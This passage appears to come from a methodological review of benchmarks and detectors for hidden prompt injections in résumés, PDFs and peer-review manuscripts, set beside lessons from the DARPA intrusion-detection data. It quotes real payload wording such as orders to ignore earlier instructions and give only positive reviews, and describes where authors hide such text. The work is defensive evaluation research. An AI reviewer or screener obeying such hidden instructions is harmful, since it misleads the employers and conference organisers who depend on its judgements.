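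The number of held-out documents also limits what the test can find. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the approximate probability of detecting the difference is

Φ((ε√*n* − *z*ₐ/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z*ₐ is the critical value, 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 400 documents, the test would detect a true accuracy of 57% about 88% of the time, but a true accuracy of 53% only about a third of the time. Reaching 88% for the smaller difference would take about 2,200 held-out documents. Using more documents for the held-out set leaves fewer for training, which may make the classifier less accurate.

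A classifier may fail to separate constructed documents from real ones because it is too weak to detect the differences. To check for this, researchers could divide real documents into two groups, slightly change the margins in one, and test whether the classifier can separate the groups. If it can't, its failure to separate constructed documents from real ones is not evidence of realism.

### Blind human judgement

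People can also try to tell constructed documents from real ones in an unlabeled mix. The judges should know the type of document well. A recruiter reading résumés, for example, would notice an impossible career or a job title nobody uses, which a classifier trained on a few hundred examples could easily miss.

A judge who looks at 20 documents, half of them constructed, must classify at least 15 correctly to do significantly better than chance at the 5% level. Someone whose true accuracy is 65% would reach 15 only about a quarter of the time, so a small panel's failure to spot the constructed documents is weak evidence that they are realistic. Having several judges look at the same 20 documents provides less evidence than collecting the same number of judgements on different documents, because all the judges may spot the same badly made file.

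Judges who see only the rendered pages can assess the carrier but not the hidden attack. To assess the payload, they need to see the extracted text and know what real payloads look like. Few recruiters have seen a real payload, and those who have probably saw the famous examples in the news. They may judge a benchmark payload realistic because it resembles a published demonstration, which is also where the payload came from.

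People and software also notice different things. The generated images with checkerboard patterns could look convincing to people and still be easy for a program to identify. A PDF can have the same problem if its text reads naturally but all its structure comes from one generator.

### Inserting attacks into real carriers

Researchers can avoid most doubts about whether the carrier document is realistic by using real documents and constructing only the attack, as Augey and colleagues did with résumés. They mainly need permission to use the documents and a way to protect personal information, both of which are easier with public papers.

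Inserting an attack into a PDF can still leave a trace, because the program that adds the text may also change the file's structure when it saves. If only the attack files are saved this way, a detector can recognise them by that structure. Saving every harmless file with the same program removes this clue, although all the files then differ slightly from the originals.

Using real carriers also does not make the payload or its placement realistic. Many real payloads depend on the document or the job. Zhang and colleagues found résumés with hidden text copied word for word from a job advertisement, and one that praised the applicant's fit with LinkedIn's culture. A random payload inserted into a random résumé lacks this connection. Zhang and colleagues' six reproduced examples also show where applicants put such text, such as near the heading in pale lettering. Augey and colleagues insert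 payloads at random positions in the extracted text, including places that few applicants would choose.

Some attacks have no separate payload. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes attacks on automated reviewers that only reword a paper. One of them succeeded in 75.1% of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In another study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by 0.45 points. Researchers cannot construct such an attack by inserting text into a finished paper, because the manipulation is in the paper's own wording.

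### PhantomLint on real papers presumed clean

Researchers can also run a detector on real documents that they assume to be harmless and count how many it flags. This indirectly tests a benchmark's harmless examples. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% on the constructed harmless documents and 5% on the real ones, the constructed ones are too easy.

Murray included such a test when evaluating PhantomLint, a detector of hidden prompts, in August 2025. PhantomLint first uses a language model to compare the meaning of passages in the extracted text with ten typical phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or recommend a candidate. If a passage looks suspicious, the program renders the part of the page where it should appear and runs OCR on the image. It counts suspicious words as a hidden prompt if they are missing from the image. This method does not depend on how someone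 hid the text.

The evaluation used 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files covering nine ways to hide text | 26 | Hidden prompt found in all |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3 flagged, all false alarms |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Hidden prompt found in all |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | None flagged |

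PhantomLint's three false alarms among 3,257 papers give a false-positive rate of 0.092%. If the papers are a random sample of similar documents, the true rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.27%. At the measured rate, if PhantomLint found every attack, about 92% of its alarms would be correct when 1% of documents contained attacks. Only about 10% would be correct when 0.01% did, which is the minimum prevalence that Augey and colleagues estimated for Indeed.

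Some of the papers may have contained hidden prompts. Murray chose these papers because the conference organisers had reported finding such prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Their authors might have removed the prompts before publication, or the wording might have been too different from the ten phrases. Murray inspected the three flagged papers but describes no check of the others. Missed prompts would hardly affect the false-positive rate, because even 30 undetected attacks would change the number of harmless papers by less than 1%. But the test cannot measure how many attacks PhantomLint missed.

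The false alarms occurred because OCR failed on short passages with non-English characters in two papers and on a long block of deliberately small print in a third. Papers from one conference share a layout and are mostly in English. Résumés from around the world contain more names in other alphabets and more unusual designs, so PhantomLint might well raise more false alarms on them.

### PhantomLint on real hidden prompts

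Murray began his collection of real attacks with 17 known manuscripts, then searched Google for more papers and résumés containing typical phrases. He opened each document and checked whether a person could see the prompt. The 113 documents with hidden prompts consisted of 65 résumés, 42 preprints (manuscripts that researchers publish before or during peer review), two theses, a book chapter and three blog posts. Most were PDFs, but 20 of the preprints and a few other documents were web pages.

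The search phrases used to find the 113 documents closely resembled PhantomLint's own list, which made it easier for PhantomLint to find the prompt in all of them. Both included an order to ignore earlier instructions, a request for a positive review and a claim that the candidate was well qualified. Almost any document the search could find would therefore contain text that PhantomLint treats as suspicious. The result is more useful as a test of the second step, the comparison with OCR, which worked in every case even though Murray did not choose how these authors hid their text.

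The number of independent cases is also smaller than 113. Some of the 20 web versions may be of the same papers as the 22 PDF preprints. Murray also notes that some payloads were identical to the default text of a tool for hiding prompts in PDFs, which the researcher Kai Greshake published in 2023. Attackers had apparently used the tool without changing its text, so a constructed payload copied from a publication is a realistic example of their attacks.

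Neither the search nor PhantomLint could find data injections, because a hidden list of skills resembles none of the ten phrases. Both would therefore miss most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues found. Murray also excluded search results containing the word "prompt", which removed articles about the subject but would also have removed any payload that used the word.

Some of the hidden prompts had purposes other than gaining an advantage. One résumé contained a request for a story about two film characters, and a thesis contained an instruction to replace every word with "cheater". One preprint contained an instruction for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase in their reviews, to expose reviewers who used a language model. A benchmark that contains only requests for jobs and good reviews would omit these purposes.

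### Eighteen manuscripts as a reference set

Murray's 17 manuscripts came from a list in Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). After the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported the practice in July 2025, Lin searched for known phrases on arXiv, a public preprint archive, and found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions. One was no longer online when Murray collected the manuscripts.

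Lin published the full text of every payload, which makes the list a convenient reference set. Described by content, the payloads are:

| Payload | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Ignore earlier instructions and give only a positive review | 7 |
| The same, addressed to AI reviewers | 1 |
| Ignore earlier instructions, review the paper positively and mention nothing negative | 2 |
| Recommend acceptance, with a list of the paper's merits | 3 |
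| The previous two texts combined | 2 |
| A detailed plan for the review, with major strengths and only trivial weaknesses | 3 |

The 18 manuscripts contain only six different texts. One of these repeats another with a form of address added, and one combines two others, so about four are independent. Lin takes the repetition as a sign that authors copied from one another rather than writing payloads for their own papers. But a search for known phrases finds copies and would probably miss original payloads.

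A benchmark of attacks on peer review should at least contain payloads like these, in white or microscopic text. An attack need not begin with an order to ignore instructions. Six of the 18 manuscripts contain no such order, compared with about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Eighteen cases with so much copying can't establish how common each technique is, but they show that a benchmark made up only of orders to ignore instructions would omit wording that several authors used.

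Lin acknowledges that the list cannot be used to measure how common hidden prompts are. Authors have most reason to hide a prompt in the version they submit for review, which usually isn't public, and they can remove it before publishing. Lin found no examples on four other preprint archives, or in published journal articles searched through Google Scholar. The practice may have been confined to computer science, or researchers in other fields may have used other phrases.

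Even these labels are open to dispute, because some people defended the hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap does not need to include a request for praise, and an instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well. The preprint that Murray found contains a request for a particular phrase, which is much closer to a genuine trap. That request needs a separate label from the requests for praise, which can reasonably count as attempts to manipulate a review.

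### Two synthetic corpora under these checks

CrackedPDFs and ResumeShield, the two synthetic corpora described earlier, do well on some of the four questions and badly on others:

| | CrackedPDFs | ResumeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | One-page files from 14 templates, none of them a résumé or scientific paper | Résumés averaging 462 characters |
| Payload | Instructions for attacks such as data theft, with added markers | Instructions to favour the candidate |
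| Placement | Includes white and tiny text, but also many combinations nobody has reported | Includes background-coloured text, but in web markup rather than PDFs |
| Proportions | One third attacks, equal quotas for techniques | 69% attacks, equal numbers for nine techniques |

A classifier could separate CrackedPDFs from most real collections by page count alone. If a share *s* of the real documents has more than one page, a rule that labels single-page files as constructed and all others as real has an accuracy of (1 + *s*)/2. If half the real documents are longer than a page, the accuracy is 75%, which gives *z* = 10 with 400 held-out documents. The classifier would not need to consider the two page sizes, three margin settings or five typefaces.

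The difference in length matters because Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector uses features such as the length and number of content streams and the density of text. A 20-page document could have values far outside anything in the training data, and the benchmark does not show how the detector would handle them. Researchers could check whether the remaining features are realistic by comparing the corpus only with real one-page memos, forms and invoices.

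The placement also differs from that of real attacks, though less obviously. An author who writes a white sentence in LaTeX or a word processor normally exports it with the rest of the page, whereas the CrackedPDFs program adds the payload to a finished file, often in a separate content stream. The text is white on the page in both cases, but the files differ in the kind of structure that the detector examines. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their results apply to arbitrary real PDFs, and they call for tests on naturally sourced documents.

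ResumeShield's carriers are of the right type but far too short. At 462 characters, a résumé has room for about 75 words, while most of the real résumés in Murray's collection were one or two pages long. The payload therefore takes up an unrealistic share of the document. *ResumeShield* reports that its filters removed an average of 26.1% of the text in attacked résumés. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the poor results of general detectors to long résumés overwhelming short payloads. For this reason alone, a detector that judges a text as a whole would probably do better on ResumeShield than on real résumés.

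Length also affects the false-positive rate. If the 32 clean résumés are of average length, they contain about 15,000 characters in total, only a few full pages. A longer document gives a detector more opportunities to mistake ordinary text for an attack, so the absence of false alarms in these short résumés is even weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. *ResumeShield* acknowledges that its documents are shorter and more uniform than real ones. Its payloads match those of applicants who give orders to a model, but the corpus contains no examples of hidden skills and experience, the most common kind of attack found in real résumés.

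Researchers can easily correct some of these problems by generating longer résumés, adding pages and changing the share of attacks, all without making assumptions about attackers. Choosing realistic payloads and placements is harder because it requires knowledge of real attacks.

### Why the harmless half is easier to validate

Real harmless documents are plentiful. About 99% of the résumés from hireEZ contained no detected attack, so a random sample can serve as a reference for harmless résumés with very little checking. If 1% of the sample were undetected attacks, they would change the accuracy of a classifier two-sample test by at most about one percentage point. The researchers could set aside 200 real and 200 constructed documents and still have thousands for training.

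For attacks, the only real documents available might be Lin's 18 manuscripts. If a classifier were trained on nine of them and nine constructed attacks, the test set would contain the other nine manuscripts and nine more constructed attacks. The classifier would need to label at least 13 of those 18 documents correctly (72%) to do significantly better than chance. Even this calculation overstates what the test could show, because the documents are not independent. A classifier could learn the text that seven of the manuscripts share and recognise it in the test set, without learning how real attacks differ from constructed ones.

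More examples would help, but they would not remove the effect of the search. Researchers can sample harmless documents at random, but the known attacks are only those that someone has found. A constructed set that matched Murray's collection would contain the attacks that a phrase search finds and no data injections. It would still pass the two-sample test, because the same attacks would be missing from both sets.

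Among the harmless documents, those that look like attacks are the hardest to check because real examples are rare. Only about 0.9% of the harmless résumés from hireEZ had accidental hidden text, so a sample of 3,000 would contain fewer than 30. These are the real counterparts of matched benign documents, and researchers need a much larger collection to check whether the constructed ones resemble them. Nobody is trying to evade that search, though, because an applicant whose software left a watermark fragment in the file doesn't know it is there. Applicants who hide text deliberately, by contrast, have a reason to change methods when a detector improves.

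## How a detector can score well by recognising the generator

One program usually makes all the attacks in a constructed benchmark, so any trace it leaves in them predicts the label. Suppose a trace appears in a share *a* of the attacks and a share *b* of the harmless documents. A detector that flags every document with the trace has a recall of *a* and a false-positive rate of *b*. If the trace appears in every attack and no harmless document, this detector gets a perfect score, although it would miss any attack made without the program.

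A trace like this is a shortcut, but many artificial features are not. The single-page format of CrackedPDFs would help a classifier two-sample test distinguish the collection from real PDFs, but it does not help an attack detector, because the attacks and the harmless files share it. A benchmark made entirely of realistic documents can still contain a shortcut. If all the attacks were in invoices and all the harmless documents were memos, a detector could get every label right by recognising invoices.

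Harmless examples can also create a shortcut if they are too uniform, because a detector can then find attacks by flagging anything unusual. Both kinds of shortcut affected a widely used benchmark for network intrusion detection.

### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

An intrusion detection system monitors computers or network traffic for signs of attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Real traffic contains private and sensitive information, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base's network instead. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight sites took part in the second round, which included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack.

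Participants received three weeks of training data, followed by two weeks of test data. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third training weeks contained no attacks so that participants could train anomaly detectors on them. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so its results depend heavily on whether the normal traffic in the test is realistic.

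In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh questioned whether the simulated traffic was realistic enough to measure false alarms, drawing mainly on the 1998 round. False alarms come only from harmless traffic, so he argued that the evaluators needed to show that simulated traffic caused them in the same way as real traffic. He found no such evidence in their publications. Real networks carry many odd but harmless packets, often because of badly written software, and some look just like a deliberate attempt to flood a server. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included such packets.

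The simulated network was also very quiet. On four days that McHugh examined, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. More traffic normally produces more false alarms, so the published false-alarm rates were probably too low for a real base.

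McHugh also had doubts about the attacks. The laboratory had adapted most of them from existing scripts and programs, and it used similar numbers in each of four categories, although probes were by far the most common in practice. In the 1998 test, 45 attacks targeted one machine and another 40 targeted two others. A developer who noticed this pattern in the training data could easily have reduced false alarms by monitoring only those machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

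His critique showed that the evaluators had not ruled out such problems, but not that the problems had affected any results. Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested for such effects in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan built a detector that should have been too simple to be useful. It reads only one byte of the packet that an outside computer sends to open a connection. During training, it records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur. During testing, it raises an alarm when an unrecorded value appears, unless another new value has appeared in the previous minute.

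They trained it on the third week of the 1999 data and tested it on the last two, in which 177 attacks were visible. They then repeated the test after mixing in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university department's server:

| Byte examined | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
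| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-to-live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

A detector that looked only at the third byte of the source address found 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%, with up to 100 false alarms. The comparison slightly favours the one-byte detector, because Mahoney and Chan picked the best byte after seeing the test results. In the earlier weeks used for development, the fourth byte had done marginally better. If they had chosen that byte in advance, the detector would have found 71 attacks, or 40%, which is still close to the leading systems.

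The source address worked as a detection signal because the simulation had few visitors. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the two attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. After those weeks, a new address almost certainly belonged to an attacker. The real server had 24,924 visiting addresses, more than half of which appeared only in the second half of the data. A public web server receives new visitors all the time, so a new address is no reason for suspicion.

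Once the training data included real traffic, the third and fourth bytes detected nothing and raised no false alarms. The real visitors had probably covered all 256 values of each byte, so the detector never saw a new one. The first byte still detected one type of attack, in which the attacker forges source addresses from an unassigned range. That detection makes sense because a genuine visitor could not have such an address.

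Each router on a packet's route reduces the packet's time-to-live byte by one. Mahoney and Chan had noticed in earlier work that this value was one lower in hostile packets than in ordinary ones. They attribute the difference to the laboratory's use of different physical machines to generate attacks and background traffic, even when both supposedly came from the same address. The attack packets apparently passed through one extra router, for a reason unrelated to the attacks themselves.

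Other parts of the simulated traffic were just as uniform. All 50,650 opening packets had four bytes of optional settings, while the real ones had from 0 to 28. Web requests named five browsers, compared with 807 browsers and other programs in the real traffic. Some real requests also contained misspelled field names. The simulated email sessions always began with a greeting command, except in two types of attack. A rule that required a greeting would catch both types, but it would also flag the roughly 3% of real email sessions that begin without one, and an attacker could easily add a greeting.

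The smurf attack contained an artefact because the laboratory could not carry it out in the usual way. A smurf attack tricks many uninvolved machines into flooding a victim with replies. McHugh notes that the simple layout of the 1998 network made a direct attack of this kind impossible. Mahoney and Chan found that the laboratory had simulated smurf in the 1999 data instead of running published attack code, and that the resulting packets contained checksum errors. A detector could recognise the simulated attack by these errors, but the replies in a real attack would come from ordinary machines, which would not normally produce them.

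### Why mixing in real traffic works

Mahoney and Chan left the simulated background in the mixture, because real traffic makes its uniformity irrelevant. Let *r*ₛ be the number of distinct values that an attribute takes in the simulation, *r*ᵣ the number in real traffic, and *r*ₘ the number in the mixture. The mixture contains every value that occurs in either, so

max(*r*ₛ, *r*ᵣ) ≤ *r*ₘ ≤ *r*ₛ + *r*ᵣ.

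With 29 simulated addresses and 24,924 real ones, the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953, which is practically the same as real traffic alone.

The method fails for attributes that hardly vary in the real data. All the real traffic went to one server, so a detector could use the destination address to separate it from the simulated traffic and learn a different model for each. Mixing would then have added a new shortcut without removing the old ones. For one system, Mahoney and Chan therefore replaced the server's address with one picked at random from the four simulated victims. They also removed rules about services such as telnet from some systems, because the real traffic didn't include those services.

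They tested five anomaly detectors in this way, allowing 100 false alarms each, or 200 for SPADE. They judged a detection plausible if the attack itself explained it. For example, a new source address is a reasonable clue when someone logs in to a password-protected service, but not when someone visits a public website.

| Detector | Plausible detections, simulated traffic | Plausible detections, mixed traffic |
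|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| PHAD | 31 of 51 | 19 of 23 |
| ALAD | 16 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| LERAD | 49 of 87 | 25 of 30 |
| NETAD | 61 of 128 | 27 of 41 |

Across the five systems, plausible detections fell by about half, from 159 to 82, while implausible ones fell by 84%, from 160 to 25. Some fall would be expected even if the detectors had not used shortcuts. Real traffic produces more false alarms, so a detector has to be stricter to stay within the limit, and it then misses some attacks that it had found for good reasons. But the much larger drop in implausible detections is good evidence that the simulation had made them possible.

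Mahoney and Chan admit that their criteria for plausibility are somewhat subjective, but they had developed four of the five systems, so they had little incentive to find that half of the detections were spurious. Their real traffic came from a single server in 2002, and some of its differences from the 1999 data reflect newer software. It also contained a few real attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, which could have hidden some of the simulated attacks by making them look normal. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the conclusion, because a detector that recognises web attacks by whether the visitor is new would fail on almost any public server.

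In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) note that researchers had used the data widely despite its known artefacts. Their network analysis tool, NetADHICT, could easily extract many of these artefacts.

### Detector results on CrackedPDFs

Thienpreecha and Subramanian looked for shortcuts in their own benchmark before publishing it. They compared six detectors on the test set of 2,919 files, one third of them attacks:

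| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency model, using extracted text | 1.000 |
| Hybrid detector, using file structure and text without the known markers | 0.960 |
| Decision-tree model (XGBoost), using file structure | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, using file structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, using extracted text | 0.390 |

The word-frequency model made no errors, while the hybrid detector missed 2 attacks and raised 78 false alarms, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not consider the word-frequency model the better detector. When they examined the words to which it gave most weight, they found parts of their program's marker and other synthetic phrases, which showed that the model had learned to recognise the program.

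The benchmark's verification step made the labels trustworthy, but it also made this shortcut perfect, because it required the marker in every attack and in no harmless file. In the notation above, *a* was 1 and *b* was 0.

As a baseline, a program that flagged every file would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Logistic regression on file structure did no better. PromptGuard's F1 is lower still because it flagged only 25.2% of the attacks, but about 86% of the files it flagged were attacks, judging by the published figures.

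The hybrid detector outperformed PromptGuard partly because it had access to the structure of the PDF and partly because it had trained on files from the same program. Thienpreecha and Subramanian emphasise the access to structure. But the models that used only structure did poorly, so the text probably accounts for much of the hybrid detector's success, and payloads from the same program are most likely to resemble one another in their text.

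### What each control rules out

Splitting the files by base document keeps a detector from scoring well by memorising those documents, but it doesn't remove the generator's traces, which are the same in the training and test sets. The Lincoln Laboratory data had separate weeks for training and testing, and a detector could still identify the attacks from their source addresses.

Matched benign documents prevent a detector from relying on some of those traces. If the program edits a harmless file in much the same way as an attack, the signs of editing cannot be used to tell the two apart. The laboratory could have done the same by sending some harmless traffic from the attack machines, which would have given it the same time-to-live values. But matching cannot remove a trace that comes with the payload. The word-frequency model classified every matched document correctly because none of them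 contained the marker.

Removing the marker text closes that shortcut, and an audit of the hybrid detector found no marker words. But researchers can only remove the traces they know about, and the payloads may still contain recurring phrases that no real attacker would use. Researchers could check this by retraining the word-frequency model on the cleaned text. If it still made almost no errors, the remaining wording would be nearly as revealing as the marker.

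Another method is to remove a whole group of features *g*, such as those describing fonts, and measure the loss:

Δ*F*₁ = *F*₁(all features) − *F*₁(all features except *g*).

If removing a group of features lowers the score a lot, the detector depends on that group. The group may still contain a shortcut when the score falls only a little, because another group may contain a second trace of the same program. In the Lincoln Laboratory data, an attack on web servers called "back" had both an unfamiliar source address and an unusual time-to-live value, so a detector that lost either clue could have used the other.

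### Why shuffling the labels cannot expose a shortcut

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also retrained the detectors on randomly assigned labels. The hybrid detector's F1 fell to 0.500 and its AUC to 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. They take this to suggest that the original labels contain real signal and that the detector does not merely exploit random artefacts in the features.

This control can catch errors in the evaluation. A detector could perform well with random labels only if those labels leaked to it, for instance through a feature that recorded the newly assigned label or through copies of test files in the training set with the same random labels. The poor result makes such leaks unlikely.

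A trace of the generator would pass the test, though, because shuffling breaks its connection with the labels too. CrackedPDFs has 9,774 files with the marker and 19,548 without it. Originally, all the marked files are attacks and none of the others are. After shuffling, about one third of each group has the label "attack", or roughly 3,258 marked files and 6,516 unmarked ones. If *T* means that the marker is present, *Y* is the original label and *Y′* the shuffled one, then

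P(*Y* = attack | *T*) = 1 and P(*Y* = attack | no *T*) = 0,

but

P(*Y′* = attack | *T*) = P(*Y′* = attack | no *T*) = 1/3.

The marker no longer predicts anything, so even the word-frequency model would fall to chance, as would a detector that understood attacks perfectly. The test therefore cannot tell the two apart. The labels do contain real signal in the paper's terms, but a marker counts as real signal just as a hidden command does.

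To expose a shortcut, researchers need to change the data so that the trace no longer predicts the label, while keeping the attacks correctly labelled. They could add the trace to harmless files and see whether the detector starts to flag them, or remove it from the attacks and see whether the detector misses them. Mahoney and Chan did something similar by mixing in real traffic. Unfamiliar addresses had previously belonged only to attackers, and the real traffic added them to the harmless data.

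### Perfect ranking and an unfamiliar attack

The hybrid detector gave the attack a higher score than its matched benign document in all 973 pairs of the main test, but it still labelled about 4% of the same files wrongly. To see how this can happen, suppose that a detector flags scores of 0.5 or more. If the benign file in one pair scores 0.1 and the attack 0.3, the detector ranks them correctly but misses the attack. If the benign file in another pair scores 0.7 and the attack 0.9, the ranking is again correct, but the detector wrongly flags the benign file.

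Ranking within pairs is useful for research because the two files share a carrier, so the carrier cannot explain the difference in their scores. It is less useful to someone who receives a suspicious PDF and has no matched harmless copy to compare it with. A perfect ranking can also come from a shortcut, because a detector that added a point for the marker would rank every pair correctly.

Because the detector had trained on attacks made by the same methods as the test attacks, Thienpreecha and Subramanian also tested it after removing a whole attack family from the training data. The detector still did well on several families, but for acrostics it ranked the attack higher in only 42.4% of pairs.

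Guessing would be right in half the pairs, so the detector had learned nothing useful about acrostics from the other families. Whether 42.4% is worse than guessing depends on the number of pairs, *n*, because the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 0.5/√*n*. With 100 pairs, 42.4% would be about 1.5 standard deviations below half, which could be chance. With 400 pairs, it would be about three standard deviations below, and the detector would have learned something that tends to favour the wrong file. Tied scores could also pull the figure below half if they were counted as errors.

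The two ranking results are therefore compatible. When the detector is trained on examples of each family, it can learn what that family adds to a document, either a general sign of hidden text or an artifact of the program that generated it. When a family is missing from training, only the general signs can help, and an acrostic shares few of these signs with white text or text beyond the edge of the page.

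The detector had the opposite problem with another held-out family, which the paper calls microglyph steganography. It ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 when separating these attacks from all the harmless files in the test. The attacks raised the scores of their own carriers, but evidently not enough to distinguish them from other documents.

Holding out attack families is the most demanding of these controls, but the same program still made the held-out attacks and inserted them into the same kinds of carrier. If all its output shares a trace, a detector could still score well by recognising that trace. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore make no claim about attacks from other generators.

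### A benchmark built around its detector

A benchmark can also be adapted to a detector when the same person develops both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, April 2026, revised July 2026) describes several detectors for an open-source project called prompt-shield. One of them looks for sudden changes in writing style, on the theory that a hidden instruction introduces a second author into the document. It divides the text into overlapping windows of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), calculates nine features for each, and measures how much neighbouring windows differ. The features include the shares of capital letters, words entirely in capitals, and imperative verbs.

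Munirathinam tested the style detector on 80 synthetic documents, 30 of which contained an attack. Existing pattern-matching rules found 24 of the attacks. With the style detector added, the system found all 30 with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000. But the attacks were largely commands in capital letters surrounded by calm business prose, which is the contrast the detector's features measure. Munirathinam disclosed that he had built the benchmark knowing what his detectors looked for, so the perfect score was not a proper held-out result.

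The July revision added a second set of 50 business documents, 30 of them attacks. This time, the payloads were polite requests in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style detector alone found none of the attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The combined system, which also includes the pattern-matching rules and a detector that compares text with known attacks, found 22 attacks and raised 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.815.

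Munirathinam exaggerates the change in the style detector's result by describing it as a collapse from 1.000 to 0.000. The style detector had not achieved the first score by itself, since the rules had already found 24 of the 30 attacks. The combined system's fall from 1.000 to 0.815 is a closer comparison. Even this is imprecise, because detecting 22 of 30 attacks is compatible with a true recall of about 56% to 86%. The attacks also came from only eight templates, which makes the result less certain still.

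The second set was not fully independent of the detectors either. The paper says it was written without knowledge of the style detector's threshold or the word lists used for comparison. But it also says the payloads imitate the surrounding prose so that they do not resemble the capitalised commands the detectors had been tuned to. Neither benchmark gives a fair estimate of how many real attacks the style detector would catch, because the first favoured it, the second worked against it, and real attackers presumably use both kinds of wording.

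Both false alarms were among the four harmless wiki pages, which switch from lists of specifications to ordinary paragraphs. The detector correctly found this change of style, but it was not a sign of an attack. The 50 harmless documents in the first benchmark, all based on the same six templates as the attacks, produced no false alarms.

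## What reproducibility secures and how benchmarks age

Anyone who runs Munirathinam's combined system on his first 80 documents should get the same perfect score. His second benchmark showed how little that score revealed about attacks with different wording. Researchers call a result reproducible in at least three senses:

- Rerunning a test means applying the same detector to the same files and getting the same numbers.
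- Regenerating a benchmark means running its program again with the same seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, and getting the same files.
- Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with newly built examples.

CrackedPDFs is unusually easy to rerun and regenerate. Thienpreecha and Subramanian published a frozen release of their code and results, deposited the files in Zenodo, and provided a single command that recalculates the published results from the existing PDFs. The program that writes the carrier documents derives its random choices for each document from a global seed, the document number and the attempt number.

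These precautions also make misleading results reproducible. A reader who saw the word-frequency model's perfect F1 might conclude that counting words is enough to find hidden prompts. Rerunning the test or regenerating the files would give 1.000 again, because the program puts its marker in every attack. A new seed would probably give the same score for the same reason. The reader would discover the mistake only by testing attacks from another source, or by inspecting the words the model relied on, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian did.

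*ResumeShield* has the same weakness. A few commands reproduce its results from a fixed seed, and only the processing times, about half a millisecond per résumé, should vary between computers. But its attack success rate of zero comes from a simulated screener, not a real model.

### What has to stay the same

| | Rerunning | Regenerating | Replicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Same | Compared with the originals | New |
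| Generator version | Not needed | Same, including fonts and libraries | Preferably a different generator |
| Seed | Same, if the test trains or samples | Same | New |
| Extraction software | Same version | Same version, if it decides which files pass verification | Stated |
| Detector version | Same | Not needed | Same, if the claim is about that detector |
| Model version | Same, if the test runs a model | Same, if a model writes the text | Stated |
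| Grading method | Same | Not needed | Same |
| Threshold | Same | Not needed | Same, or chosen before the new test |

Researchers can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do, to confirm that a file is unchanged. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security detectors, uses hashes to tie each set of results to its exact source data. Hashes are less convenient for regenerated PDFs because many programs write the creation time into the file, so two PDFs with the same pages and hidden text can have different hashes.

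A detector's threshold is easy to overlook when reproducing a result. During the LLMail-Inject contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. When they later reran two kinds of detector on the collected attacks, they used a threshold of 0.99, at which neither flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails. A stricter threshold lowers recall, so repeating the later test with the contest's settings would give different numbers from the same emails and detectors.

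Even the speed of a service can affect a result. Zhang and colleagues set a time limit for their image comparison, and this limit excluded some long résumés. More of them would have remained in the sample if GPT-5 had responded faster.

Researchers can repeat a detector test on frozen files for years if they keep the detector and its software. A test of attack success also requires the target system. When the target is a hosted model, one that runs only on its provider's computers, the provider can retire it or change it without changing its name. In the compliance trials by Khodayari and colleagues, 4,400 of the 5,200 runs used open models, which other researchers can store. The other 800 used two closed models, and nobody will be able to repeat those runs once the providers withdraw the models.

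Some detectors depend on hosted models too. Zhang and colleagues describe their detection methods as fully reproducible, but both detectors rely on GPT-5 for the final judgement. The rule-based detector will still select the same suspicious text after GPT-5 changes, but the verdicts on it may differ. The image-comparison detector also uses GPT-5 to identify hidden text, so its selection may change as well.

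Saved outputs are a partial substitute. Microsoft would not allow the release of one classifier from LLMail-Inject, so Abdelnabi and colleagues published its output for every submission. Other researchers can recalculate recall and success rates from these outputs, but they can't find out how the classifier would have labeled an email that nobody submitted.

### What the résumé and web studies released

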